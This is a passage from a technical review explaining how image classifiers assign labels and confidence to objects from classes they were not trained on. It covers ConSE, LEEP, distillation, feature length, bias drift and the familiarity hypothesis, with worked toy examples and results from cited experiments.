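Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the label with the $t$-th highest probability, $s(\hat{y}_t)$ is its word vector, and $Z$ is the sum of the $T$ probabilities. Without further training of the network, ConSE then ranks the unlisted names by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as $f(x)$. If a picture gets 0.6 for "lion" and 0.4 for "tiger", the average lies between the two words' vectors, probably near that of "liger", the name of their hybrid.

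The table gives the results for $T = 10$. The last column is the chance that a random guess would be right.

| Categories tested | Number of names | Right name ranked first | Right name in top five | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within two steps of a listed class in the tree | 1,589 | 9.4% | 24.7% | 0.063% |
| Within three steps | 7,860 | 2.7% | 7.8% | 0.013% |
| All other ImageNet categories | 20,841 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 0.005% |

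The probabilities contain information about the unlisted categories, since 9.4% accuracy is about 150 times the random rate. It is harder to tell whether they become less informative with distance, because accuracy falls sharply as more distant categories are added, but the number of possible names also grows thirteenfold. Relative to random guessing, ConSE does better on the full set, at roughly 290 times the random rate. *Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) offers two separate hypotheses for why an unseen class might be hard to name. Either no known class is near it, or other unseen classes are close enough to be confused with it. The paper's example of an easy class is the morel, a mushroom with an accuracy of 0.63. But the morel has a known class nearby (the agaric) and also has no unseen class with the same parent in the tree, so this example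 can't show which condition matters.

Norouzi and colleagues also measured how near the network's labels are to the true category. They counted how many of its top five labels were among the five most relevant ones, judged by distance in the ImageNet tree. The share was 18% for categories within two steps, 16% within three, and 7% for all categories. These figures are hard to interpret because the most relevant labels could include classes the network was not trained on and cannot return. Even a network that always chose the nearest trained classes would score well below 100%.

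ConSE can suggest what an unlisted object is, but only after someone has established that it is unlisted. When the candidate names include the 1,000 listed ones as well as the 1,589 unlisted ones, the share of pictures with the right name in first place drops from 9.4% to 0.3%, because the averaged vector usually lies closest to a listed name.

These numbers also come from an early network that labelled only 55.6% of pictures from its own 1,000 classes correctly. A better network would probably give more informative probabilities. More recently, *How Far Is Too Far?* ranked a network's wrong labels by their distance from the true class, but it used pictures that show only the background of an object from a trained class. Its ranking is therefore about how a classifier labels backgrounds, not how it labels objects from classes it wasn't trained on.

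### Classes that take more than their share

Newer evidence from outside ImageNet shows that classifiers usually assign images of an unseen class to a few known classes. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tested classifiers on three sets of plankton images, where their accuracy on known classes was between 96% and 98%. They assigned each unseen category mainly to one or a few known classes. For example, they labelled most bivalves (such as mussels) as gastropods (such as snails). A biologist who used such a classifier to count plankton in a sample full of bivalves would therefore overcount mainly gastropods.

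Bivalves and gastropods are both molluscs, so similarity may explain that result. The experiment also shows that probability can concentrate even when the features were not trained on the known labels. The features came from DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels, and the researchers trained only the classification layer.

A classifier can also assign objects from many unseen classes to a few known ones. *From Flows to Functions* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies household devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, from their internet traffic. Each known device has a fingerprint that records how consistently it uses each network service. The system finds the fingerprint most similar to the new traffic and names that device, or outputs "unknown" if the similarity is too low. The researchers fingerprinted 13 types of device and then added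 traffic from 22 others. The system rejected ten of the new types more than 99% of the time and three more over half the time, but it often failed to reject the remaining nine. About 80% of the wrongly accepted cases were assigned to two known devices, 49% to an internet camera and 31% to a smart speaker. The precision for that camera (the share of cases labelled as the camera that were correct) fell by as much as 0.90, so the label was usually wrong.

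This system has no softmax, so softmax can't cause the concentration. The concentration may partly result from how much of the feature space a class covers. Azizi and colleagues gave most devices additional fingerprints to allow for changes in behaviour, and they warn that more fingerprints make overlap more likely. Overlap occurs even among known devices. Two of the 13 used the same single network service, so their fingerprints had the same direction and the system needed the amount of traffic to tell them apart.

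Similarity explains even less when the inputs are unrelated to the known classes. Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, recorded which labels two networks returned for random noise, computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, and street-view house numbers. One network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing pictures. Nayak and colleagues give only class numbers, so the table uses the names that usually go with those numbers in each dataset.

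| Network | Images | Most frequent label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | Frog | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Drawn shapes | Dog | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Cat | 54.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | Bag | 49.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Drawn shapes | Bag | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | House numbers | Bag | 37.6% |

The CIFAR-10 network labeled 49,971 of 50,000 noise images "frog". Noise images differ in almost every pixel but have the same overall statistics, so the network probably computes nearly the same features for all of them. It labeled only 23 of the 50,000 house-number images "frog", so it did not use that label for unfamiliar images in general. In the clothing network, "bag" was the most common label for all three sources. A class can therefore receive many images from one unfamiliar source or from several, and neither house numbers nor noise images obviously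 resemble the classes they are assigned to.

Both networks had the same number of training pictures for every class, so class frequency cannot explain these results. Where frequencies differ, they add a pull of their own. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ given image $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of training pictures that belong to $y$. Suppose a picture fits two classes equally well but one had 100 times as many training pictures. The probabilities, considering only these two classes, are then 0.99 and 0.01. In terms of logits, the frequent class has an advantage of $\ln 100$, or 4.6. The fox's "cat" logit is only 1.6 above its "dog" logit. If the toy classifier had learned from 100 times as many dogs as cats and its "dog" logit had risen by 4.6, it would label the fox "dog" with a probability of 0.95. That label may look more sensible,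 but the reason for it would be the number of dog pictures and not anything about the fox.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, looked for this pull toward frequent classes in a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many pictures as its smallest. With each of the three detection methods they examined, the unseen pictures wrongly accepted as known tended to have the labels of frequent classes. The methods also tended to reject known pictures from rare classes. These results cover only the unseen pictures that a detector accepted. A detector that more readily rejects pictures with rare labels will leave mostly frequent labels among those it accepts, so the pull on all unseen pictures may be weaker.

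For objects on the list, the pull is often correct. If dogs really are 100 times as common as cats where the classifier is used, an ambiguous animal probably is a dog. For an object off the list, these frequencies are irrelevant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the label should affect how far one trusts a detector. They correct the detector's estimate of $P(s \mid x)$, the probability that the object is on the list, by multiplying it by

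$$\beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, s)}{P(y)}$$

where $\gamma_y(x)$ is an adjustable factor for each class and image. Take two classes that make up 90% and 10% of the training pictures, and set both factors to 1/2. If the classifier is certain of the frequent class, $\beta$ is 0.56, and if it is certain of the rare one, $\beta$ is 5. A frequent label is thus weaker evidence that the object is on the list than a rare label is. The correction is only as good as the factors, however. With a constant factor, the AUROC of their detector fell slightly, from 90.1% to 89.8%, but it rose to 92.2% when a network learned the factors.

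### How much the probabilities reveal about the object

The top label depends on the network's features, how much of the feature space each class takes up, and class frequencies. The full set of probabilities contains more information than the top label, so it might seem possible to recognise a fox by the particular mixture of probabilities it gets for cat, dog and truck.

The probabilities do not fully determine the object's features. They depend only on the gaps between logits, and three classes have only two independent gaps, while the toy classifier has three features. Some changes to the features therefore leave every probability the same, such as adding 0.5 to fur and 0.4 to wheels. An ordinary cat has logits of 4, 2 and −3, and a fluffy toy cat on wheels with $z = (1.5, 1, 0.4)$ has logits of 4.2, 2.2 and −2.8. The gaps are identical, so both objects get probabilities of 0.880, 0.119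 and 0.001.

Norouzi and colleagues also ran ConSE with only the top label, which shows how much the lower-ranked labels add. In that version, if the top label is "sea lion", ConSE simply returns the names closest to "sea lion". For categories within two steps of a listed class, it ranked the right name first 9.3% of the time, compared with 9.4% when it used ten labels. The right name was in the top five 23.7% of the time, compared with 24.7%, and in the top twenty 38.7%, compared with 41.8%. Using all 1,000 labels was slightly worse than using ten. Most of the information that ConSE extracted was therefore in the top label. The other probabilities may still be informative, because averaging word vectors is a crude way to use them.

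Norouzi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, another use for the lower-ranked labels. The average of two word vectors of length 1 has a length close to 1 if they point in similar directions, and is shorter if they point in different directions. Two labels with 0.5 each give an average of length 0.95 if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is 0.8, but only 0.71 if the vectors are at right angles. The length would therefore distinguish a picture whose probability is split between two breeds of dog from one whose probability is split between "sea lion" and "cowboy boot", even if the probabilities were the same. A split between unrelated labels might be a sign that no label fits, though a photograph that contains both a sea lion and a boot would give the same result.

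A researcher who has labelled examples of the new classes can interpret the probabilities without word vectors. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, used this idea to estimate how well a trained network could be adapted to new classes. They call the network's probabilities for the new pictures "dummy" distributions, because the old labels may have no meaningful connection to the new ones. LEEP, short for Log Expected Empirical Prediction, measures whether these probabilities are still informative.

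The calculation begins by running all $n$ new pictures through the network. Let $p_k(x_i)$ be the probability of known class $k$ for picture $x_i$, and let $y_i$ be the new class of that picture. LEEP first adds up how much probability each new class gives to each known class, and then divides to find how likely each new class is when the network returns a given known one:

$$\hat{P}(y, k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} p_k(x_i), \qquad \hat{P}(y \mid k) = \frac{\hat{P}(y, k)}{\sum_{y'}\hat{P}(y', k)}$$

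These values define a simple classifier for the new classes. It draws a known label at random according to the network's probabilities and then draws a new label according to $\hat{P}(y \mid k)$. The LEEP score is the average logarithm of the probability that this gives to the correct new class:

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\Bigl(\sum_k \hat{P}(y_i \mid k)\,p_k(x_i)\Bigr)$$

Suppose the new pictures are equal numbers of the foxes and plain aeroplanes above. The classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.83 for a fox and 0.38 for an aeroplane, so $\hat{P}(\text{fox} \mid \text{cat})$ is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.38), or 0.69. The corresponding values for "dog" and "truck" are 0.45 and 0.003. The probability of "fox" for a fox picture is about 0.83 × 0.69 + 0.17 × 0.45, plus almost nothing from "truck". Using unrounded values, this is 0.647, and the probability of "aeroplane" for an aeroplane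 is the same. The LEEP score is $\ln 0.647$, or −0.44, where 0 is perfect and −0.69 is the score for guessing between two classes. If the second class were wolves with the same features as the foxes, the score would be −0.69, because the probabilities would not distinguish the two classes.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP cannot exceed the average log-probability achieved by the best new classification layer trained on the same features, provided that their simple classifier is among the candidates. In the example, LEEP is much lower. Fur is 1 for every fox and 0 for every aeroplane, so a new layer could separate them almost perfectly and achieve an average log-probability close to 0. The toy network's features distinguish foxes from aeroplanes much better than its probabilities do. This is why people who adapt a network to new classes usually keep its features and replace its classification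 layer.

Nguyen and colleagues built 200 new tasks, each with 2 to 100 classes chosen at random from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They report that LEEP predicted how accurate the adapted networks would be. For a network trained on ImageNet, its correlation with the actual accuracy was up to 30% better than that of the best competing measure. Part of the correlation may come from the varying number of classes, because tasks with more classes are usually harder and, as Nguyen and colleagues note, also tend to have lower LEEP scores. LEEP also evaluates a whole set of labelled pictures, so a person who has only one unlabelled picture of a fox cannot calculate $\hat{P}(\text{fox} \mid \text{cat})$.

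In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) report an experiment that seems to show that a network can recognise a class it has never seen. They trained a large network on handwritten digits and a smaller one to reproduce the large network's probabilities, a method called distillation. To give small probabilities more influence, they divided the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 20, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between two probabilities shrinks to 1.4 to 1. The small network made 146 errors on the 10,000 test digits when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities.

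Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the pictures used to train the small network. It made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised most threes without having been trained on any. Most of its errors occurred because the bias for "3" was much too low. When they raised this bias by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of "3" against any other digit by 33, the total fell to 109 errors, 14 of them on threes. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, so the corrected figures are somewhat optimistic. They also trained the small network only on sevens and eights. Its error rate on all ten digits fell from 47.3% to 13.2% when they lowered the biases for those two digits by 7.6.

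The threes are not an unseen class in the way the fox is. The small network had an output for "3", and the large network had trained on labelled threes. Each 2 or 8 came with the large network's estimate of how much it resembled a 3, and the small network could learn the shape of a 3 from many such estimates. A classifier for cats, dogs and trucks has no output for "fox" and gets no estimates of how fox-like each dog is.

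The experiment shows that very small probabilities can carry information about similarity. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million for "3" and one in a billion for "7", while another 2 gets the reverse, depending on how each was written. But Hinton and colleagues warn that training places almost no constraint on logits far below the average, so they can be very noisy. When they made the small network much smaller, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which suggests that ignoring the lowest logits helped. The "cowboy boot" on the sea lion's list may therefore reflect a real similarity in the features, or noise.

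ConSE, LEEP and distillation all need outside information to connect a pattern of probabilities to a class missing from a network's outputs or training examples. ConSE gets it from word vectors, LEEP from labelled pictures of the new classes, and the small digit network from the large one. Without it, the probabilities for an unseen object may reveal more about the classifier than about the object. Nayak and colleagues trained a small network to match their CIFAR-10 network's probabilities for house numbers and celebrity faces, none of which belong to a CIFAR-10 class. The small network then labelled 75.9% of real CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 83.0% for the original. They had to choose pictures that the original network spread more evenly over the ten labels than the noise images, nearly all of which it labelled "frog". Trained on those noise images without further alterations,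 the small network reached only 14.4%, against 10% for guessing.

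## Why confidence usually falls on unseen classes

Classifiers are usually less confident on unfamiliar images, although ordinary training doesn't require them to be. If their outputs for these images were arbitrary, confidence would separate known images from unfamiliar ones no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, collected published results and found values between about 0.75 and 0.99. Methods built to measure unfamiliarity typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. In their own tests, they trained an 18-layer network on each of five sets of small images in turn and used the other four sets as unfamiliar data. Confidence alone reached an average AUROC of 0.877. The AUROC was lowest (0.786) when the network was trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and highest (0.963) when it was trained on handwritten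 digits.

These figures show that confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar images than on known ones, but it can still be high. A network that gave every known image a confidence of 0.999 and every unfamiliar one 0.97 would have a perfect AUROC. Most of the tests also paired very different kinds of images, such as digits and clothing, and Pearce and colleagues warn that confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data. They attribute the drop in confidence to two side effects of ordinary training, one in the class weights and one in the features.

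### Evenly spread class weights

The loss for a cat picture is lowest when the "cat" logit is far above the others. Weight decay makes long weight vectors costly, so training widens the gaps partly by turning the weight vectors of different classes away from each other. Three or more vectors can't all point in opposite directions. The best compromise is an even spread, in which all $K$ vectors have the same length $c$, every pair is separated by the same angle $\theta$, and the vectors add up to zero. The squared length of their sum then determines the angle:

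$$0 = \Bigl\lVert \sum_i w_i \Bigr\rVert^2 = K c^2 + K(K-1)\,c^2\cos\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos\theta = \frac{-1}{K-1}$$

The first term comes from multiplying each vector by itself, and the second from multiplying it by each of the others. The angle is 180° for two classes, 120° for three, 96° for ten and almost exactly 90° for a thousand.

Pearce and colleagues prove that this layout minimises the loss plus a penalty on the weights if the classes are equally common and their average feature vectors have the same length. At the optimum, the biases are zero and the features of each class form a tight cluster in the direction of its weight vector. The weights of several trained networks came reasonably close to this. The match was worse with many classes, because related classes such as dog breeds share features and their weight vectors point in somewhat similar directions. The toy classifier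 is an extreme case, with a cosine of 0.82 between its "cat" and "dog" weight vectors, whereas three evenly spread vectors would have a cosine of −0.5 between each pair.

The layout matters because confidence is low near the boundary between two classes, where their logits are almost equal. An unseen object stands out only if its features lie closer to a boundary than those of nearly all known images. Spreading the known clusters evenly keeps them far from every boundary and leaves a wide low-confidence region between them.

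To test whether this matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the class weights of a small network in various layouts and trained only the layers before them. The known classes were three handwritten digits, and the unfamiliar data were pictures of clothing. Every layout gave about 99.5% accuracy on the digits, but only two gave a high AUROC: the even spread and the one the network learned when its class weights were free to change. Because accuracy hardly varied, the difference in AUROC can't come from how well the networks recognised digits. However, the experiment used only one small network and three runs per layout.

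One of the uneven layouts, the "sandwich", places one class between two that point in opposite directions, with weight vectors of (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A feature vector of (1, 0) points in the same direction as the third class's weight vector and gets a confidence of 0.665. Turning it 26° away, to (0.9, −0.44), raises the confidence to 0.70, because the turn lowers the middle class's logit more than the third's. If the three weight vectors were evenly spread and still of length 1, the same turn would lower the confidence from 0.69 to 0.64.

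### Feature length as an inverse temperature

Evenly spread class weights make low confidence on unseen objects possible but don't ensure it. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on points in a plane, and it was highly confident about points far from the data even though its class weights were well spread. The second cause they give for lower confidence on unseen classes is that deep networks filter out whatever doesn't help separate the known classes.

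A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. A filter's output is largest when a patch of the image matches its weights, and in the later layers the filters match patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains many of these patterns, so its feature vector tends to be short. If the image does contain some, they usually occur in combinations that no known class has, so the vector points in an unusual direction.

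Both effects appear in the logit when it is written as a product of lengths and a cosine, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weights of class $k$:

$$\ell_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

The length of the feature vector, $\lVert z\rVert$, multiplies every logit. Halving it has the same effect as dividing the logits by a temperature of 2, so feature length acts as an inverse temperature. For the fox, whose features are (1, 0.8, 0), the toy classifier gives these probabilities as the vector shrinks:

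| Fox's features multiplied by | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 1/4 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Pearce and colleagues prove that, without bias terms, shortening the feature vector lowers the confidence whatever the class weights are. The order of the labels stays the same unless the vector shrinks to zero.

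This explains most of the toy classifier's low confidence on the plain aeroplane, which got 0.42 for "truck" and 0.38 for "cat". The aeroplane's feature vector has a length of 0.36, compared with 1.28 for the fox. If its vector were as long as the fox's, the aeroplane would get 0.56 for "truck". That is still well below the fox's 0.83 for "cat", because the aeroplane's vector points almost as much towards "cat" (a cosine of 0.16) as towards "truck" (0.22).

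A variant of the equation with which Pearce and colleagues summarise their account shows how length and direction combine. Suppose the class weights are evenly spread and an object resembles one class more than the others, which it resembles equally. Since the weight vectors add up to zero, so do the cosines, and each of the other classes has a cosine of $-\cos\theta/(K-1)$. The confidence is then

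$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{K}{K-1}\,s\cos\theta\right)}$$

where $s$ is the feature length times the weight length. With ten classes, $s = 10$ and features pointing straight along a class's weights, the confidence is 0.9999. Halving either the length or the cosine lowers it only to 0.97, but halving both lowers it to 0.64. An unfamiliar image can therefore have noticeably weaker features than a known one and still get a confidence that looks high.

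Two experiments by Pearce and colleagues support the idea of filtering. In the first, they trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then fed it $2^{27}$ random patterns, about 134 million. The five patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but, judged by eye, contained traces of that digit. This suggests that high confidence needs at least some of the features of a known class, though it concerns only the most confident outputs. In the second experiment, they added layers to networks trained on digits or clothing. Accuracy soon stopped improving, but the AUROC for telling the two datasets apart kept rising. They suggest that filters in deeper layers cover more of the image and match larger patterns, which an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain.

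Filtering also explains why two-dimensional examples, like Herta and Voigt's spirals, make overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs look worse than it is in image classifiers. A network with only two input coordinates has little to filter out. Moving far from the data in a plane also usually means making the coordinates larger, which lengthens the feature vector and raises the confidence. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so an unfamiliar photograph usually differs from the training data in its patterns rather than in the size of its values.

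### Drift towards the training label frequencies

As the fox's features shrink to nothing, the toy classifier's output approaches equal probabilities only because it has no biases. Most networks have them, and they stay the same for every input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs tend to approach the best constant prediction, meaning the output with the lowest average loss if the network had to give the same one for every input. If a share $f_k$ of the training examples belongs to class $k$, the average cross-entropy loss of a constant output $q$ is

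$$-\sum_k f_k \ln q_k$$

which is lowest when every $q_k$ equals $f_k$. For a classifier, the best constant prediction is therefore the label frequencies in the training data.

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets of images and text. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on corrupted ones, and trained on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. Other tests went from product pictures to clip art, and from some customers' Amazon reviews to other customers'. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a separate simple classifier to tell it from the training set. The resulting score runs from 0.5, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1. They then measured how far the network's output $p$ was from the label frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the test set:

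$$D(p \,\Vert\, f) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{f_k}$$

If the toy classifier had trained on equal numbers of cats, dogs and trucks, this distance would be 0.64 for the fox and 0.37 for the fox with halved features.

The distance between the networks' outputs and the best constant output fell as the test sets became more unfamiliar, for both convolutional networks and transformers. One of the text results is less convincing than the rest because Kang and colleagues kept only the Amazon reviews that the network misclassified, and misclassified examples tend to get lower confidence anyway. Also, when all classes are equally common, a smaller distance only means that the output is more even, which shorter feature vectors alone would cause. Networks that predict a number and its variance give stronger evidence of a drift towards the best constant. Their predicted variance rose towards its best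 constant value as the inputs became more unfamiliar, but it would have fallen if the outputs had only shrunk.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds biases. The proposed mechanism is that the multiplication produces a smaller result for unfamiliar images, so the output depends mostly on the accumulated biases. The result is smaller because features of training images lie mostly in the few directions that the matrix amplifies, while those of unfamiliar images lie partly outside them. In networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, the shrinkage grew from layer to layer and with the amount of rotation or noise. Kang and colleagues also set the features in one of the last layers to zero and calculated the output from the biases alone, which closely matched the best constant prediction. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern. The researchers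 derived both effects mathematically for a simplified network with two classes, but there the bias matches the label frequencies only if the training examples closest to the boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

If the classes are not equally common, this drift can change the label and raise the confidence. Suppose the toy classifier's training pictures are 30% cats, 60% dogs and 10% trucks, and each class has a bias equal to the logarithm of its share. The fox now gets 0.71 for "cat". With halved features, it gets 0.52 for "cat" and 0.47 for "dog". With quartered features, "dog" leads with 0.56, and with all features at zero, "dog" gets 0.60. The confidence falls and then rises, though the classifier has less and less information about the animal. A network trained on 95% dogs would approach a confidence of 0.95 for "dog" as the features shrink to zero.

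A nearly constant output would also explain why Nayak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.9% of noise images "frog". Even when the classes are equally common, small differences between the accumulated biases would put the same label first every time. But the label counts can't confirm this, because a network that confidently assigned noise to "frog" would produce the same counts.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they slightly altered handwritten digits to cause errors, the outputs moved further from the label frequencies than those for ordinary digits, and the features became larger. The second exception involved a network that estimates age from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the best constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away and made the features larger. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because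 it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. In both cases the altered images were unfamiliar as a whole but apparently contained more of something the network had learned to detect.

All these experiments test covariate shift, so the correct label is still on the list. The datasets closest to unseen classes keep the labels but replace the subclasses, as if a classifier trained on some breeds of dog were tested on others. An object from an unseen class could give a different result because it may have strong features of a known class in the wrong combination. Extending the result to unseen classes requires separate evidence that their feature vectors are also short.

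### Feature lengths for unseen classes

Some of that evidence comes from splitting a single dataset into known and unseen classes. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and found that the feature vectors of the other four were much shorter than those of the six. Dietterich and Guyer repeated the split with a different network in 2022 and found that, on average, about ten features exceeded a value of 1 for a picture of a known class, compared with about six for a picture of an unseen class.

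Newer work finds the same tendency but also shows that length is an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity. In *DAVIS* (2026), the mean, standard deviation and maximum of each feature's activations were all higher for in-distribution images in most feature dimensions. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that a large share of out-of-distribution images had comparatively short feature vectors in SwinV2-B, an image transformer. But in SwinV2 and DeiT3, another transformer, the lengths also varied strongly within and between the known classes. Where lengths vary this much, some pictures of known classes will have feature vectors as short as those of unseen objects. Pearce and colleagues' proof assumes that average lengths are equal across classes, which was roughly true of the 18-layer networks they examined.

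### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer argue that when a classifier's largest logit is low for an unseen object, the main reason is that the features of the known classes are absent, not that the network has detected something new. They call this the familiarity hypothesis. The parrot that got 0.33 for every label is a simple example. It has no fur, ears or wheels, and its feathers add nothing to any logit if the weights on them are zero.

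The hypothesis concerns the size of the largest logit, but the loss does not fix the overall level of the logits. In practice, small starting weights and weight decay mostly fix it. Dietterich and Guyer found that the weights for each feature add up to almost zero across the classes, as they do in an even spread. The average logit is then also close to zero, so the largest logit is roughly equal to its distance above the average.

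Dietterich and Guyer tested the hypothesis on a classifier with eight known classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and seven unseen ones, including cats, buses and sofas. To find features that depend on the object rather than the background, they blurred the object in each picture of a known class and noted which features changed. For each picture of an unseen class, they then calculated how much these features lowered the logit compared with an average picture of the predicted class. Nearly all the variation in the largest logit across 857 pictures of unseen classes came from features that a known object normally activates and that count in favour of its class. In the picture with the lowest top logit, weakness in these features accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of about 7.5. This is good evidence that missing features matter. It is weaker evidence that new features don't, because the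 features were sorted by their response to known objects, so a feature that only unseen objects activate would have looked neutral and been left out of the calculation.

If low confidence comes from missing features, hiding part of a known object should make it look unknown. Suppose a curtain covers a cat except for some fur, so that $z = (0.4, 0, 0)$. The toy classifier, without biases, gives it 0.45 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", far below the fox's 0.83. Any threshold that rejected the fox would also reject this cat. Dietterich and Guyer tested this prediction with their blurred pictures. The largest logit separated ordinary pictures of known and unseen objects with an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell to 0.540, so the largest logit barely distinguished blurred dogs and trains from unseen objects. However, the blur removed most of each object's content,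 and a smaller obstruction might have a much smaller effect.

The hypothesis also implies that training on additional classes should help, because the network would learn more specific features that fewer unseen objects share. With ten known and ten unseen CIFAR-100 classes, training on the other eighty as well raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. Many theories would predict that better features help. Stronger evidence for this hypothesis is that the unseen pictures still activated fewer features than the known ones after training on all ninety classes.

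A third prediction is that the Mahalanobis method, which scores an image by the distance between its features and the nearest class average, should do worse than the largest logit. Dietterich and Guyer expected this because the distance, unlike a logit, doesn't weight features by their relevance to each class. On the CIFAR-10 split the method reached an AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.883 for the largest logit, and it was well behind on four other splits too. But *Mahalanobis++* suggests a different reason for such failures. In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they were in-distribution, so the method accepted many unfamiliar images as known. Lengthening the feature vectors of those images improved detection. The poor results may therefore be due more to unseen objects having short feature vectors than to the method including irrelevant features.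 Methods that use all the features can also beat confidence. On Pearce and colleagues' mostly far datasets, a model of how the known features were distributed had an average AUROC of 0.926, against 0.877 for confidence.

The most troubling prediction is that a classifier will treat an unseen object as known if enough familiar features are present. A picture of a cat with a parrot on its back has $z = (1, 1, 0, 1)$ and, with feather weights of zero, gets the same 0.88 for "cat" as a picture of a cat alone. Dietterich and Guyer describe this case but don't test it. They suggest finding the separate objects in a picture and scoring each one. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes a system that calculates the largest logit for each detected object but then averages these logits over the image, which could still hide one new object among several familiar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues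 give a real example of the problem, in which a strong model confidently labelled a picture of a flying fox in front of oranges as "orange".

The familiar features can also belong to the unseen object itself. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to mistake unseen classes for known ones they closely resemble, with high confidence. The paper offers this as an intuition, but the toy classifier does make this mistake with the fox, which has nearly all the features of a cat. The fox gets 0.83 for "cat", only 0.05 less than a real cat.

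## When the classifier is nearly certain about an unseen object

An object can have fewer of a cat's features than the fox does and still get a higher confidence in "cat". Suppose an aeroplane has two sharply pointed fins and has retracted its landing gear, and the toy classifier's ears feature responds to both fins, so that $z = (0, 2, 0)$. The logits are 4 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", and the confidence in "cat" is

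$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + e^{0} + e^{-2}} = \frac{54.60}{54.60 + 1 + 0.14} = 0.98$$

An ordinary cat gets only 0.88. The gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits depends only on the ears feature, and it is 4 for the aeroplane and 2 for the cat. The aeroplane's lack of fur therefore barely matters. Even if its fins registered only as strongly as a cat's ears, with $z = (0, 1, 0)$, the aeroplane would get 0.84. Li and colleagues explain in general terms that a classifier for cats and dogs can confidently mislabel an aeroplane that looks like neither but has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

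A classifier can be nearly certain about an unseen object because the object shares features with one of the labeled classes. Extrapolation can also make it nearly certain, when an input produces features much larger than those of the training images. A person can also construct such an image by searching for one that the classifier labels with high confidence.

### Shared features

In the toy classifier's feature space, the fox at (1, 0.8, 0) is only 0.2 from the cat, so a method based on features could hardly separate them. The finned aeroplane is 1.4 from the cat, so a method that compared all three features could tell them apart, even though the softmax gives both the same label.

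Li and colleagues showed dogs to a classifier for aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The dogs were like the fox, because their features largely overlapped with those of a known class, cats. The classifier was about 95% accurate on its own three classes, so high accuracy on the known classes does not prevent overlap. In another experiment, they trained a small network on cars and trucks and showed it dogs. It confidently labelled clear pictures of dogs "truck", and its confidence was distributed almost exactly as it was for real trucks. Dogs are a far unseen class for this network, so confident errors can occur on far classes as well as near ones. But a network with two labels needs to learn little more than one distinction, and it confidently labels any object that falls well to one side of it.

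Classifiers with the 1,000 ImageNet labels make such errors too. Li and colleagues tested several on the "striped" class from a dataset of textures. Scores computed from the logits, including confidence, separated the striped pictures from ImageNet pictures about as well as guessing would. This may be because stripes are a strong feature of some animals among the labels, such as zebras. However, some striped pictures may show actual zebras, for which a confident "zebra" would be correct.

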